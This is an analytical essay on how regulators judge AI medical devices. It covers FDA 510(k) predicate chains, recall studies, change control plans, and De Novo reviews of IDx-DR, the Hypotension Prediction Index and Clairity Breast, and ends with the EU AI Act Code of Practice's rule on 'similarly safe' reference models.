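The same guidance describes risks that could easily count as different questions. An AI device may become less accurate when its input data change, and its users may not notice. It may also be systematically wrong for some groups of patients, sometimes in ways nobody foresaw. A program that measures an organ by fixed rules can also fail on unfamiliar images, but an engineer can read the rules and work out where. For a trained model, reviewers need to know which patients were in the training data, a question that never applied to the older program. But if reviewers ask only whether the software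 measures accurately, the same question applies to the trained model and the older program.

In practice, reviewers seem to accept the broader question. Innolitics' *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared neural networks with rule-based predicates "without ceremony". *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third of those devices came from non-AI devices in the first generation.

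That share has hardly changed. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found 141 different main predicates behind the AI devices cleared in 2024, of which 91 (64.5%) used AI and 50 did not. The predicates had a median age of 2.2 years. A quarter were less than about 1.2 years old, so hospitals had little time to find their faults before another company relied on them.

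### Predicates for other tasks

Muehlematter and colleagues also found that tasks changed frequently along the chains, especially in radiology, which they consider a safety concern. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traces 98 programs that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritise disease. One family descends from OsteoDetect, which looks for wrist fractures. Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, cited OsteoDetect as its predicate and then became the most common predicate for later breast programs of the same type. In another branch, a program that looks for collapsed lungs cited one that looks for broken bones.

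Innolitics found at least 85 AI devices whose predicate examined a different region of the body, about one in 15 of those it could compare. One program that measures ovarian follicles has a predicate that outlines the chambers of the heart. The predicate for a phone app that reads urine test strips was a desktop laboratory analyser.

The article by Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice, recommends that a company whose device is too different from any predicate first get clearance for an intermediate device. Clarius, an ultrasound company, obtained clearance for a device that measures the bladder, then used it as the predicate for one that measures the prostate. The FDA judges each comparison separately, so a company may be able to get a device cleared this way even if it differs too much from the original predicate to be cleared directly.

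A device cleared through a predicate for a different organ may still have been tested on the organ it is meant for. According to Innolitics, the FDA repeatedly asked companies to show how accurately their software worked in the new part of the body. Whether this evidence is enough depends on what the tests measured.

### From blocked arteries to neck fractures

All 67 triage programs that Youssef and colleagues traced descend from ContaCT, which entered the market in 2018 through De Novo classification. ContaCT checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts a stroke specialist if it finds one. Its descendants cover widely varying diseases, but the researchers found no mismatch in function among them, apparently because they treated triage as a single function.

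Within months, the Israeli company Aidoc became the first to cite ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries, as the predicate for a program that looks for a different condition. Aidoc's program, BriefCase, looks for bleeding in the brain and alerts a radiologist. In the clearance file that Innolitics republishes, *K180647 · Aidoc Medical, Ltd.*, Aidoc argued that the two programs' indications differed only slightly, because both brought urgent scans to a doctor's attention sooner and left every scan in the normal queue.

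In 2019 Aidoc used the brain-bleeding version as the predicate for one that looks for neck fractures. In its summary in *K190896 · Aidoc Medical, Ltd.*, the company calls the two versions "identical in all aspects" except for the images used in training. It also argues that both raise the same safety question, whether the software detects findings accurately, but that question applies to almost any program that reads scans.

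| | BriefCase for brain bleeding (2018) | BriefCase for neck fractures (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | ContaCT, for blocked brain arteries | BriefCase for brain bleeding |
| Scans in the test | 198 | 186 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 93.6% (86.6–97.6%) | 91.7% (82.7–96.9%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 92.3% (85.4–96.6%) | 88.6% (81.2–93.8%) |
| Average time to the software's alert | 4.5 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
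| Average time until a radiologist opened the scan in normal care | 72.6 minutes | 58.4 minutes |

Neither accuracy test compared the new program with its predicate, ContaCT. Running ContaCT on the same scans would have made no sense, because it doesn't look for bleeding. The predicate determined which questions the company had to answer, and the company answered them with direct evidence.

For later versions, Aidoc measured accuracy against a fixed goal. Innolitics' record of a 2024 version for neck fractures lists a goal of at least 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The software scored 92.1% for sensitivity and 92.6% for specificity. This part of the test works like an absolute criterion, so it limits drift. The figures for neck fractures show no decline from 2019 to 2024.

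The goal does allow one. The predictive values in the 2019 file imply that about 10% of neck scans show a fracture. At that rate, the 2019 version would raise about 1.1 false alarms for every fracture it found and miss about one fracture in 12. A version with exactly 80% sensitivity and specificity would raise 2.25 false alarms for every fracture it found and miss one in five.

The comparison of times is weaker evidence. It compares when the device sent an alert with when a radiologist opened the scan, so the benefit is real only if radiologists respond quickly to alerts. In the 2024 test, the company compared the alert time with the predicate's instead of with normal care. A new version can match its predicate on speed without anyone checking again whether patients get treated sooner. For one later modification, according to Innolitics, the FDA required no new clinical data, and the file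 referred to the evidence for six earlier clearances.

Even so, developers in these chains could test their devices against known answers. Aidoc could do this with scans because radiologists already knew how to recognise a neck fracture. An unprecedented task would lack such answers. For example, nobody could label the right choice in advance for an AI system that reconfigures a national power grid every second.

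The FDA doubts that success with one disease carries over to another. In April 2026 it refused a petition by the AI company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that the expertise, data collection and methods for establishing the right answer may all differ between diseases. It also said that over several years it had put every submission under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of deficient performance tests or results, even though many of the manufacturers had earlier clearances for similar software. So although a device for one disease can serve as the predicate for a device for another, the FDA doesn't accept the old device's test results as proof that the new one works.

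### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a search of FDA records for recalls of 950 AI devices. The search found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Of those events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance. The paper describes this as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

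That contrast is probably too strong. Most AI devices are recent, and the November 2024 search could not include third-year recalls of devices cleared in 2023. One problem could also produce several recall events. After allowing for the short follow-up, the researchers estimated that 3.4% of AI devices are recalled at least once within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. Maisel's figures for all 510(k) devices imply about 6% after roughly three and a half years, so AI devices may not be recalled much more often than others.

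Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if companies recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10% of those without it.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied (4.8%). The unadjusted recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those whose records lacked this information. After adjustment for other features, devices with missing information had 1.39 times the hazard of a recall. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model,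 ran from 0.84 to 3.52, a range that includes 1, the value for no difference. The researchers still counted this as a higher risk because their rule required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

Hardware may explain part of the difference between the studies. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for whether a device included hardware. If AI scanners are less likely to have clinical studies than diagnostic programs, faults in the scanners could make a lack of clinical studies look more dangerous than it is. But Ren and colleagues used a method that shrinks uncertain effects towards zero, so their estimate may be too low.

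The studies also counted recalls differently. Ren and colleagues took their 43 recalled devices from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which covered every device listed by the end of August 2024. Lee and colleagues matched their own list to the FDA's recall database three months later. They found 17 more recalled devices. Their list had 47 more devices in total, but that is unlikely to account for the difference, so the matching methods probably explain more of it.

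Neither study tested whether a device's predicate affects its risk of recall. Windecker and colleagues recorded predicates, but Ren and colleagues' model didn't include them. The results therefore don't show whether AI devices are more likely to be recalled when their predicate had no AI, examined another part of the body or had itself been recalled.

Recalls are also a poor way to detect wrong answers. In its reply to Harrison.ai, the FDA rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when such software changes in ways that affect safety. After a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell without a biopsy whether the software's warning was correct.

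### Approving changes in advance

AI developers often want to improve a model after it goes on sale. If a change is significant, the company normally has to apply for a new clearance and can cite its own earlier version as the predicate. *Regulating AI Adaptation* uses this pattern to identify updates. A series of updates can drift away from the original device, as can any other chain of predicates.

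Before the device goes on sale, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. For example, it might retrain a program on scans from new hospitals.

Whether a plan limits drift depends on the baseline it sets for each update. If a program detects 94% of fractures and each version may be up to one percentage point worse than the one it replaces, sensitivity could fall to 84% after ten updates without the FDA reviewing any of them beforehand. If every version must instead detect at least 92% on fresh scans, the total permitted loss stays at two points. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, comparing each update with every approved version kept drift small without giving up earlier improvements.

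Under US law, if a new device cites a device that has a plan as its predicate, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it originally authorized, not with versions changed under the plan. An unreviewed update therefore can't lower the baseline for other companies, although a maker can submit its latest version for separate clearance.

A plan can also help when a change outside the device, such as a hospital's new scanner, makes the software less accurate. A company with a suitable plan can retrain the software quickly, while a ban on changes would leave patients with the less accurate version. But the company has to notice the decline first, and a plan that covers only intended improvements may not require it to check for one.

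Few companies use these plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in the FDA's summaries for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). Innolitics counted 12 among 86 authorizations in the second quarter of 2026 (14%). The FDA suggested that such plans could meet some of Harrison.ai's aims. The company replied in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that they don't solve its main problem, which is the amount of evidence needed to bring to market a program that looks for many conditions.

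### Proposed remedies

Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the company supplied confirmatory data. This suits software that hospitals use on many patients. To estimate a sensitivity of about 92% to within three percentage points, a company would need roughly 310 scans that truly show a fracture. If 10% of scans show one, the company would need about 3,100 scans in total, which a group of busy hospitals could collect quickly. Experts would still have to determine which scans show fractures independently of the software, because fractures it missed would otherwise go uncounted.

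A deadline would also avoid a weakness in the FDA's orders to study vaginal mesh, which let products stay on sale for years without results. But patients treated before the deadline would bear the risk, and the FDA would have to review data on hundreds of devices a year. The agency would also need to stop companies from citing a device whose clearance had lapsed. Otherwise, devices cleared through it could remain on the market after it was gone, as happened with the ProteGen sling.

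Lee and colleagues also suggest requiring prospective testing, in which researchers plan a study and then follow new patients instead of using old scans. Such studies are rare. Windecker and colleagues found reported clinical studies for 505 devices. Of these, 41 had a prospective study without random assignment and 12 had a randomised trial, although about half of the records didn't specify the design. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, researchers had evaluated outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three devices.

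The recall data give little evidence that prospective studies prevent recalls better than tests on stored scans. Recalled devices with prospective validation averaged 2.0 recall events each, and those with retrospective validation averaged 1.9. This comparison leaves out devices that were never recalled, so it can't show whether prospective studies prevent recalls. A stronger argument for prospective studies is that tests on stored scans can't show how doctors respond to the software. In Ren and colleagues' study, problems with how people used a device were among those most often linked to recalls. A prospective study could also measure whether BriefCase's alerts lead to earlier treatment, which the company had to assume in its comparison of times.

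A more radical proposal is to regulate medical AI like drugs, requiring direct evidence for each product instead of comparison with a predicate, so an old program's unknown safety would no longer matter. The drug model fits AI less well after approval. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device to drive equitable adoption*, which discusses a scheme designed for medicines and vaccines, argues that a model's effectiveness, unlike a drug's, is not fixed. A drug acts on human biology, which differs little between hospitals, while a model's accuracy depends heavily on the data it receives and how people use it. A successful trial in one hospital may therefore be weaker evidence that the model will work in another, and an update could make the result out of date.

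Full drug-style trials would be excessive for software that only reduces noise in an image, or for a small update to a program that can be tested well against known answers. They make more sense when software starts to influence treatment in a new way, because a predicate's accuracy can't show whether patients benefit. Drug regulators monitor drugs for harm after approval, and Lee and colleagues recommend similar surveillance for AI. That surveillance would require better reports than the FDA now receives. Alshahrani cites a study of 943 adverse event reports on AI devices in which missing details made it hard to tell whether the AI had caused the problem.

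## AI diagnostics with no earlier device

Some AI devices have no predicate, meaning an earlier device to compare them with, and reach the market through De Novo classification. Reviewers then need another way to judge whether the device is safe and useful. For IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, they relied on expert readings of the same patients' eyes. For Clairity Breast, which estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer, they used a pass mark taken from older risk models. For the Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure during surgery, they accepted accuracy figures without a comparison.

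### Risks, controls and a new class

A company that applies for De Novo classification asks the FDA to place its device in Class I or II based on the device's own risks rather than its similarity to another device. Under the test in the FDA's (2025) order for Clairity Breast, the controls for the class must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. General controls, such as the duty to report injuries, apply to almost every device. The FDA writes special controls for a single type of device, and these can require tests, warnings, training or monitoring after sale.

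Reviewers list the ways in which the device could harm patients and set controls against each one. The FDA's decision summary for IDx-DR, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, has a short list:

| Risk | Controls |
|---|---|
| A false alarm leads to unnecessary procedures | Clinical testing, software checks, a protocol for technical changes |
| A missed case delays examination or treatment | Clinical testing, software checks, a protocol for technical changes, labelling |
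| The operator takes photographs that the software can't use | Labelling, training, tests with real users |

If the FDA grants the request, its order creates a new type of device with its own name, definition and special controls. The company can start selling immediately, and its device can serve as a predicate. Later devices of the same type normally need only 510(k) clearance, but they must also meet the special controls. If the FDA declines the request, the company must generally seek premarket approval or collect more data and apply again.

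The FDA has 120 days by law to decide on a De Novo request, but it usually takes longer. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a median review time of 264 days for De Novo requests and 134 days for 510(k) submissions among AI devices listed by November 2024. IDx-DR took 89 days from receipt to decision, Clairity Breast 266 and the Hypotension Prediction Index 536.

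De Novo review requires reviewers to know how a new device could do harm, even though it doesn't require an earlier device. Reviewers could identify the harms easily for IDx-DR because doctors have long experience of what happens when a screening test is wrong. Nobody has comparable experience of the grid-switching AI, so no control would address any risk that its reviewers failed to foresee.

The list also doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. To decide that, reviewers need evidence of performance and a standard to judge it by. The three devices differ greatly in both.

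| | IDx-DR (2018) | Hypotension Prediction Index (2018) | Clairity Breast (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What doctors already had | Specialists who examine the retina | Continuous blood pressure readings | Risk models that use facts such as age and family history |
| What counted as the right answer | Majority vote of three expert readers | Whether blood pressure then fell too low | Whether a biopsy confirmed cancer within five years |
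| Preset goal | 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | None reported | Score above 0.64 for ranking patients by risk |
| Patients in the main data | 900 enrolled in a new study | 52 and 204, from stored recordings | 44,112, from stored mammograms |

### IDx-DR and the expert readers

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR is software that checks for more than mild damage. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software indicates whether the patient should see an eye specialist or be retested later. No clinician has to read the photographs. The company that makes IDx-DR announced that the software was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA had authorized (University of Iowa Research Park, 2018).

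The device had no predicate, but the task was familiar, so the company could check the software against experts. At ten primary care sites, newly trained operators with no previous experience of eye photography took the pictures for IDx-DR. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre graded these images without knowing the software's result, and the study treated their majority vote as the correct answer, or reference standard.

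This standard is demanding because the readers had better images than the software and far more training than an ordinary clinic could offer. A study of this design also can't show that software is better than the experts who set the reference standard, because it counts every disagreement as the software's mistake.

IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4% (95% confidence interval 81.9–92.9%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 patients, a specificity of 89.5% (86.9–93.1%). Both estimates exceeded the preset goals. The software found every patient with more advanced disease (level 43 or higher on the readers' scale).

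The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% goal, so true sensitivity may have been lower than that. Missing results add to the doubt, because the company could fully analyse only 819 of the 892 patients who completed the study. The company's worst-case calculation, which assumed that all 35 patients without a completed expert reading had the disease, put sensitivity at 80.7%.

For Clairity Breast, the FDA later compared the goal with the lower end of the confidence interval rather than with the estimate. IDx-DR would have failed on sensitivity under that rule. With only 198 diseased patients, it would have needed an observed sensitivity of roughly 90% to show that its true sensitivity was above 85%. How strict a goal of 85% is therefore depends on how much uncertainty the regulator allows.

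The study compared IDx-DR with expert readers, who were the right reference for accuracy. The right baseline for benefit was the care that patients would otherwise have received, and the study didn't make that comparison. The FDA argued that a test in primary care could reach people who don't see an eye specialist, and that the disease progresses slowly enough for a later screening to catch some missed cases. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how many flagged patients then see a specialist. Suppose that 200 patients have the disease, only half ever visit a specialist, and specialists detect 95% of the cases they see. Specialists would find 95 cases. IDx-DR would flag about 174 of the 200, but those patients would still need a specialist's examination and perhaps treatment. Under these invented figures, screening in primary care would lead more patients to care only if more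 than about 55% of those flagged went to a specialist.

### Predicting low blood pressure

During surgery, low blood pressure can deprive organs of oxygen. The Hypotension Prediction Index estimates the likelihood that a patient's mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, will fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The software analyses the pressure wave from a catheter in the wrist and updates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 seconds. A score above 85 sets off an alarm, which means the patient is likely to have low blood pressure within 15 minutes.

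Edwards Lifesciences developed the index and validated it on stored recordings from two groups of surgical patients. Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software* gives the results from the FDA's decision summary. In the group of 52 patients, the alarm had a sensitivity of 83.7% and a specificity of 99.8%. In the group of 204, specificity was similar, at 99.4%, but sensitivity was only 65.8%, so the alarm missed about one event in three. The company also tested the device on five pigs in which researchers lowered blood pressure through bleeding or a drug. A simulation with 15 clinicians tested whether they understood the display.

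One objection to the validation is selection bias, which arises when the cases in a test differ systematically from those seen in use. Edwards tested the index on selected "events" and "non-events", and the decision summary doesn't explain how the company chose the non-events. If most came from calm stretches of surgery when blood pressure was well above 65, almost any sensible alarm would have stayed silent.

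An invented example of 1,000 moments not followed by hypotension shows how large the effect could be. In 800 of them, mean pressure is above 75 mmHg and the alarm goes off 1% of the time. In the other 200, pressure is between 65 and 75 mmHg and the alarm goes off 40% of the time. A test that includes only the first group gives a specificity of 99%. A test that includes both groups has 88 false alarms in 1,000, which gives a specificity of 91.2%.

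That drop in specificity would matter greatly to an anaesthetist. If hypotension followed 5% of all moments and the alarm had the 65.8% sensitivity found in the larger group, about 85% of alarms would be correct at 99.4% specificity, but only about 28% at 91.2%. The proportions in Edwards's data are a poor guide to the operating room, because events made up 67% of the samples in the smaller group and 34% in the larger one.

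The other objection is that a patient's current blood pressure might predict hypotension about as well as the index does. The catheter that the index requires already puts this pressure on the monitor, and a simple alarm could go off whenever mean pressure fell below, say, 72 mmHg. The decision summary includes no comparison with such an alarm.

The warning times in the summary give some reason to suspect that the two alarms would often agree. Among the 52 patients, scores from 95 to 99 preceded hypotension by a median of 1.3 minutes, and scores from 85 to 89 by four minutes. Blood pressure that will fall below 65 in little more than a minute is probably close to 65 already. BD's product page, *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index™ Software*, advertises prediction "up to 15 minutes in advance". NICE's *Acumen IQ sensor for predicting hypotension risk* (2021), a British briefing on the technology,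 describes the 15-minute warning as a claim. Some warnings come that early, but a typical one gives much less time.

The index plausibly has an advantage because the pressure wave contains information that its average does not, such as how fast pressure rises with each heartbeat. The device also displays related measurements that may help a doctor find the cause. Under the label, doctors are not supposed to base treatment on the score alone, which limits the harm from a false alarm. But none of this shows that the score predicts better than the average pressure already on the monitor.

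### A simple rule as the baseline

For a new function, a simple rule is often the right baseline because it shows what the new system adds to what anyone could do with information already available. The Hypotension Prediction Index had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95 in one group and 0.88 in a larger one. The AUC is the chance that an alarm system gives a higher score to a moment before hypotension than to one that isn't followed by it, and guessing would give 0.5. If an alarm based on current blood pressure reached 0.87 on the recordings where the index reached 0.88, the machine learning would have added almost nothing, while patients would still bear any risks from the new software.

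The comparison also takes little extra work. The recordings Edwards used to test the index already contained every patient's blood pressure, so the company could have calculated the simple alarm's results without enrolling anyone else. If both alarms are tested on the same recordings, poorly chosen non-events may distort the comparison less than they distort either accuracy figure alone. They can still hide a real difference, because two alarms that both perform perfectly in calm moments might differ in borderline ones.

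Fischhoff and colleagues' view that acceptable risk is a choice between alternatives leads to the same baseline, because a hospital deciding whether to adopt the index can choose the simple alarm instead. For the grid-switching AI, an equivalent rule might leave the network alone until a line is overloaded, then make the one change that best relieves it. Engineers could run this rule and the AI in the same simulations.

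A simple rule is a baseline for usefulness more than for safety. Reviewers would still have to examine rare failures, such as a nationwide collapse, separately. But a system that does no better than the simple rule offers no benefit to weigh against the risk of those failures.

### Clairity Breast and the older risk models

Clairity Breast estimates a woman's chance of being diagnosed with breast cancer within five years, using the same four mammogram images that radiologists examine for signs of existing cancer. According to a company news release in Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), the software uses patterns that may be invisible to the human eye. Radiologists don't make such estimates by eye, so there was no expert reading to serve as a reference. The software isn't part of the radiologist's interpretation, as AuntMinnie's *Clairity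 deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* notes, and doctors see its score only after the radiologist has finished.

The company could still test it quickly because the outcomes were already in hospital records. Innolitics' *Allix5*, which reproduces the decision summary under the software's original name, describes a study of 77,511 past mammograms from five sites that had supplied no training data. Biopsies had confirmed cancer within five years of 1,723 of them. Although nobody had made these predictions when the mammograms were taken, researchers could run the software on them later and check its predictions against those records.

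Testing on archived records works well when a device only predicts. It works less well for software that predicts low blood pressure, since an anaesthetist may have treated a patient in time and prevented the event the software would have predicted. Archives are weaker still for a system that acts, such as the grid controller, because they record what followed from the operators' decisions and can't show what would have followed from different ones.

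The FDA's goal for Clairity Breast was an AUC above 0.64, based on the performance of traditional risk models, which rely heavily on facts such as age and family history. The software met this goal with an AUC of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.69–0.72).

Part of that success came from cancers that were already present. In 439 of the 1,723 cases, about a quarter, the radiologist had found the mammogram suspicious and a biopsy confirmed cancer within 90 days. Without these cases, the AUC fell to 0.66, which still met the goal, but by two points instead of six. The FDA considered the results for women who did not already have cancer especially important because their future care may depend on the score.

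The study didn't run the older models on the same women, so the comparison is indirect. AUC depends on who is in the study. For example, a model scores higher when ages vary widely, because cancer is more common in older women. A risk model that scored 0.64 elsewhere might have scored higher or lower at these five sites.

The decision summary contains enough data to compare the software roughly with a very simple rule, which is to rank women by age group. Cancer followed 1.2% of the mammograms of women under 50, 2.1% of those aged 50 to 64 and 3.4% of those aged 65 or over. If every mammogram without a confirmed cancer counts as cancer-free, ranking by these three groups alone gives an AUC of about 0.60, and the software's 0.70 is well above that. The software's AUC within each age group was 0.68 or 0.69, so it was doing much more than estimating a woman's age from her mammogram. When cancers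 already present were excluded, however, the AUC within each age group fell to 0.64 or 0.65.

Scores with an AUC of 0.66 can still be useful when they are very high or very low. Among women without a current cancer, 5.7% of those with scores in the top tenth developed the disease, compared with 0.6% of those in the bottom tenth. But the software had predicted an average of 8.7% for the top group, about 1.5 times the actual rate. The FDA therefore required a warning that scores above 5% may greatly overstate the risk. Results were also weaker for some groups, including Black women without a current cancer, for whom the AUC was 0.63 (0.59–0.66), below the goal that the software had met overall.

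All of this evidence concerns prediction. The study used past mammograms, so no woman's care changed because of her score, and the results can't show whether using the software saves lives. According to the FDA, a falsely high score may lead to unnecessary scans or preventive drugs, and a falsely low one may lead a woman to skip screening.

The score could affect many women. The decision summary mentions guidelines that recommend extra screening or prevention above a five-year risk threshold, such as 1.7% or 3.0%. Roughly 60% of the women in the study scored above the lower threshold and about a third scored above the higher one. The balance of benefit and harm from extra scans depends on how many cancers they find early and how many false alarms they cause. A trial could compare screening with and without the score, and the most relevant baseline would be care guided by an existing risk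 model.

The special controls require the company to monitor the software's performance after sale and report it to users. Monitoring could reveal that the software has become less accurate with new equipment or in a different population, but checking accuracy alone would not show whether the software is beneficial. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has since given its first score to a patient, according to AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*.

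### How the first device becomes the baseline

A De Novo decision affects many more devices than the one under review. Alshahrani found that each of the 40 De Novo grants for AI devices had its own product code, the label the FDA uses for a type of device. By June 2026, the FDA had used 22 of those codes for 181 later 510(k) clearances. Of the 19 grants made before 2023, 16 had at least one later clearance under their code. The code created for ContaCT, the stroke program from which the triage programs descend, accounts for 85 of the later clearances. The next largest are 21 for software that helps diagnose breast MRI scans and 19 for software that finds polyps during colonoscopy.

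A later device that shares the first one's code may have cited another device with that code as its predicate. The count also leaves out devices in other classes that cite a De Novo device. Even so, later devices in a class must meet its special controls, so the evidence required for the first device can shape the evidence for dozens of others.

Those controls often specify what a company must measure but not how well its device must perform. The controls for IDx-DR's class require clinical tests of sensitivity and specificity but include neither goal from the original study. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* describes a competitor that the FDA cleared in the same class in 2022. The competitor's goals were sensitivity above 82%, three points lower than IDx-DR's goal, and specificity above 87%, 4.5 points higher. It achieved 93.0% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity, so performance didn't decline in this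 case, even though the FDA hadn't held it to IDx-DR's goals.

IDx-DR also became the baseline for its successor. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists equivalence to version 2.0 as the standard for the 2022 update, which the developer tested on data from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%, almost the same as before. Reusing the same patients' data makes it easier to detect a change in the software. It can't show whether patients or cameras have changed since the trial, and a developer who repeatedly tests updates on the same data may gradually fit the software to that data.

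A gap in the original evidence for the Hypotension Prediction Index could carry over to later devices. The special controls require a company to describe and justify how it selected its clinical data, which addresses the first objection, but they don't require a comparison with current blood pressure. A later device could therefore match the index and still predict hypotension no better than the blood pressure reading on the monitor. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) reports that two later devices for intensive care name the original index software as a predicate. The FDA first authorized the index for patients in the operating room, and a later clearance listed by Innolitics also covers nonsurgical patients.

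The FDA could prevent this by writing the simple rule into the special controls. Each new device in the class would then have to predict better than current blood pressure does on the same recordings, by a margin fixed in advance. There is still time to choose such a baseline for Clairity Breast's class, since Innolitics lists no other device in it. The existing controls require only that a company justify its performance goals clinically, so the next applicant could propose a goal other than 0.64.

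### Generative AI with open-ended outputs

IDx-DR, the Hypotension Prediction Index and Clairity Breast all produce a narrow range of results: a referral decision, a score or a percentage. Evaluators can count how often such results are right. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, may accept almost any question and give a different answer each time, which makes its accuracy harder to measure. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) discusses this difficulty, but it was written for a meeting of the agency's advisers and doesn't set policy.

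One problem is that the device's intended use becomes hard to define, because the device can start doing a different task. The three earlier devices could make mistakes but couldn't do this. The FDA gives the example of a program that summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient. If the program invents a diagnosis, it has gone from summarising to diagnosing, and reviewers who listed the risks of summarising might not have considered those of diagnosing.

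The paper also suggests that generative devices will often lack a usable predicate. Even if one had the same intended use as an older, non-generative device, the FDA thinks its technology would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, which would rule out 510(k) clearance. This is stricter than the FDA's usual treatment of AI, since reviewers have accepted rule-based devices as predicates for neural networks. The stricter treatment is reasonable if a generative device can fail in ways that its predicate's outputs would not have allowed.

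De Novo review would still need a way to measure performance. The FDA says that testing every conceivable input is unrealistic and that current numerical measures may not fully capture performance. A company may also know little about the general-purpose model its device is built on, and another firm may change that model after the FDA's review. The agency therefore expects to rely more on monitoring after sale, and mentions special controls that would require a company to give notice when a device isn't performing as intended. Monitoring can find problems that nobody predicted, but only after patients have used the device, and somebody must be able to recognize a wrong answer. According to Zapotoczny and colleagues, the FDA had not authorized any device based on a large language model as of March 2026.

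Developers can reduce the problem by restricting what the device does. The FDA suggests controlling inputs and outputs and limiting models to a particular topic, so that existing tests still apply. A language model that read retinal photographs and could return only "refer" or "retest" could go through the same trial as IDx-DR. A chatbot that discussed any symptom with any patient would need a separate reference standard for each kind of advice it gave, and experts may not agree on the right answer for some of them.

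## The EU rule on similarly safe AI models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind general chatbots, and places extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced ones. It calls the risks of those models systemic because the models could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Under Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter, a developer can skip some of the work for a new model that is about as safe as one already accepted.

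The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the official text is on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists Meta and Chinese AI companies as notable non-signatories. The experts who led the drafting expected the Safety and Security chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

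### Safe reference models

Appendix 2 calls the baseline a "safe reference model". A model qualifies separately for each systemic risk, so it might be a valid baseline for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. Every developer has to assess at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have completed the Code's full assessment. In that assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces any that are not. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes developers know this about their own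 models. For anyone else's model, the developer needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

For models released after the Code was published, the comparison therefore depends on an earlier absolute criterion. Developers define measurable "risk tiers", usually levels of dangerous capability, and use them with a safety margin to decide what risk is acceptable. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, but each company chooses its own tiers.

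### When a new model qualifies

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions. First, the developer must look for risks again and foresee no materially different scenario in which the new model could cause harm. Second, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark (a quick standard test of what a model can do). Third, the developer must know of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, available tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to materially increase the risk, and must have no other reason to expect an increase.

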